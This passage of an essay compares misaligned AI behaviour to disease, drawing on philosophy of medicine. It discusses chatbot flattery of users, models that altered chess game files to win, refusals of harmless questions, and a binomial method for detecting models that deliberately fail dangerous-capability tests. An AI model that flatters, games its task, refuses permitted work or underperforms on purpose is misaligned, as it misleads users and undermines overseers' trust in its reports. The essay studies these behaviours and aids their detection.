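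The comparison is weakest on the question of norms. Boorse holds that what a healthy hen is like is a biological fact, not an economic one. If a hen lays too many eggs, her bones will weaken even if the farmer wants the eggs. A chatbot has no comparable standard of health that is independent of what people want. Its flattery is a fault only because it goes against the wishes of developers, users or others the model affects. Truth is the best candidate for an independent standard, since a wrong birthday is wrong whatever anyone prefers. But truth is a standard for statements, and it can't serve as a standard of health for models because a model can invent birthdays for a novelist's characters without anything being wrong with it.

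Harm doesn't support the comparison with disease either. On Wakefield's definition, as Schulz and Scheuber give it, a disorder harms the person who has it, but a model's flattery harms the user. Schulz and Scheuber set aside the question of whether anything can harm the model.

Doctors' caution about symptoms applies to AI much better, since Dubiński and colleagues found that an apparent cure for misalignment can merely hide it. Boorse remarks that controlled diabetes is still a disease, whereas controlling scurvy eliminates it. OpenAI's instruction not to mention goblins worked like insulin, because it controlled a habit the model still had.

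The cause of a learned habit lies partly outside the model, in the data and scores used to train it, so treating one model is different from preventing the habit in others. If developers train the flattery out of one model but keep the click score that rewarded it, the next model may well learn to flatter again. Deleting the score would not stop the model they have already trained from flattering. Similarly, closing a contaminated well protects people who have not yet drunk from it but does not cure those who have. Public health is therefore a better guide here than the treatment of individual patients.

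### Diseases that come from normal processes

Many diseases depend on processes that are working much as they usually do, so misaligned behaviour could resemble disease even if nothing in the training broke.

A tumour grows through selection among the body's own cells. Cells that divide more often than their neighbours leave more descendants, which inherit the tendency. Suppose one cell in a million leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the rest. Its line will make up half the tissue after about 1,390 generations. In general,

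share after n generations ∝ starting share × wⁿ

where w is the number of descendants each cell leaves per generation. This has the same form as the RL optimum, p₀ exp(r/β). The logarithm of w takes the place of the reward, and the number of generations takes the place of 1/β.

Cancer combines faults with selection, as the imagined crash does, because it usually involves damaged or miscopied DNA and cells that escape the controls that would normally stop them. Whether fast division counts as a success also depends on whether we judge it by selection among cells, which favours it, or by selection among whole animals, which favoured cells that stop dividing. Flattery similarly succeeds when judged by clicks and fails when judged by developers, although the developers' standard comes from what they want and the animal's comes from its ancestry.

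Jeong compares a case in which models told to win at chess altered the game's files instead of playing better moves to autoimmune disease, in which a working immune mechanism attacks the wrong target. Autoimmunity is a good comparison, but it may fit goal misgeneralisation better than the chess case. In rheumatic fever, antibodies made against streptococcal bacteria also attack the heart, because some heart tissue resembles the bacteria. In goal misgeneralisation, too, a response learned on one target carries over to another that shares its features. The chess models hit the target they were given, but the instruction had described it badly. Some other autoimmune diseases begin with a faulty gene, so the label "autoimmune" does not by itself indicate whether misaligned behaviour comes from the normal training process or a separate fault.

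Evolved traits can also do harm when the environment changes. A taste for sugar helped people when sugar was scarce but serves them badly now that it is plentiful. Richters and Hinshaw (1999), in *The Abduction of Disorder in Psychiatry*, use this kind of possibility against Wakefield, arguing that evolved processes can lead to mental disorder without any dysfunction. The CoinRun agent is a close parallel, because its habit of running to the right failed only when the researchers moved the coin. GPT-4o's flattery is different, because users rewarded it in the same sort of conversation in which it later did harm.

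The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, one of the founders of evolutionary medicine, adds that we should expect useful defences to misfire. Suppose an animal uses 1 unit of energy by running away, and loses the equivalent of 100 by staying when a predator is there. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If the chance is only just above that, about 99 in 100 of its escapes will be unnecessary. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. A model may refuse harmless questions about poisons for the same reason, if its developers penalised dangerous answers far more heavily than needless refusals.

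Comparing misaligned behaviour to disease misleads people mainly when they take it to mean that the model contains an invader or a broken part, and that removing it would leave a healthy model. The comparison is much more accurate for diseases that are normal processes with bad results.

### What clinical method can offer

AI researchers may find the way doctors report cases more useful than their diagnoses. Doctors first recognised AIDS from a cluster of case reports about unusual infections in previously healthy young men, and they could connect the reports because each contained enough detail to compare. Jeong's format requires the model's version and instructions, how the observer obtained the evidence and how strong it is, and other possible explanations for the behaviour. An observer using this format to report Grok's praise of Hitler would have had to explain how restored instructions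 led to unprompted Nazi references.

Neuropsychologists have also developed ways to tell whether a patient can't do something or won't. The same distinction matters in deciding whether a model's behaviour is misaligned. Schulz and Scheuber describe a memory test in which each question has two possible answers. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half of them right by guessing. The chance of getting three or fewer right out of 20 is

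(1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.13%

so a patient with that score probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Researchers could use the same arithmetic on a model that they suspect of deliberately failing a test of dangerous abilities. They would need to choose questions that the model answers correctly in other settings, because a model that had learned a common myth, or had trained on swapped labels, could score just as badly while doing its best.
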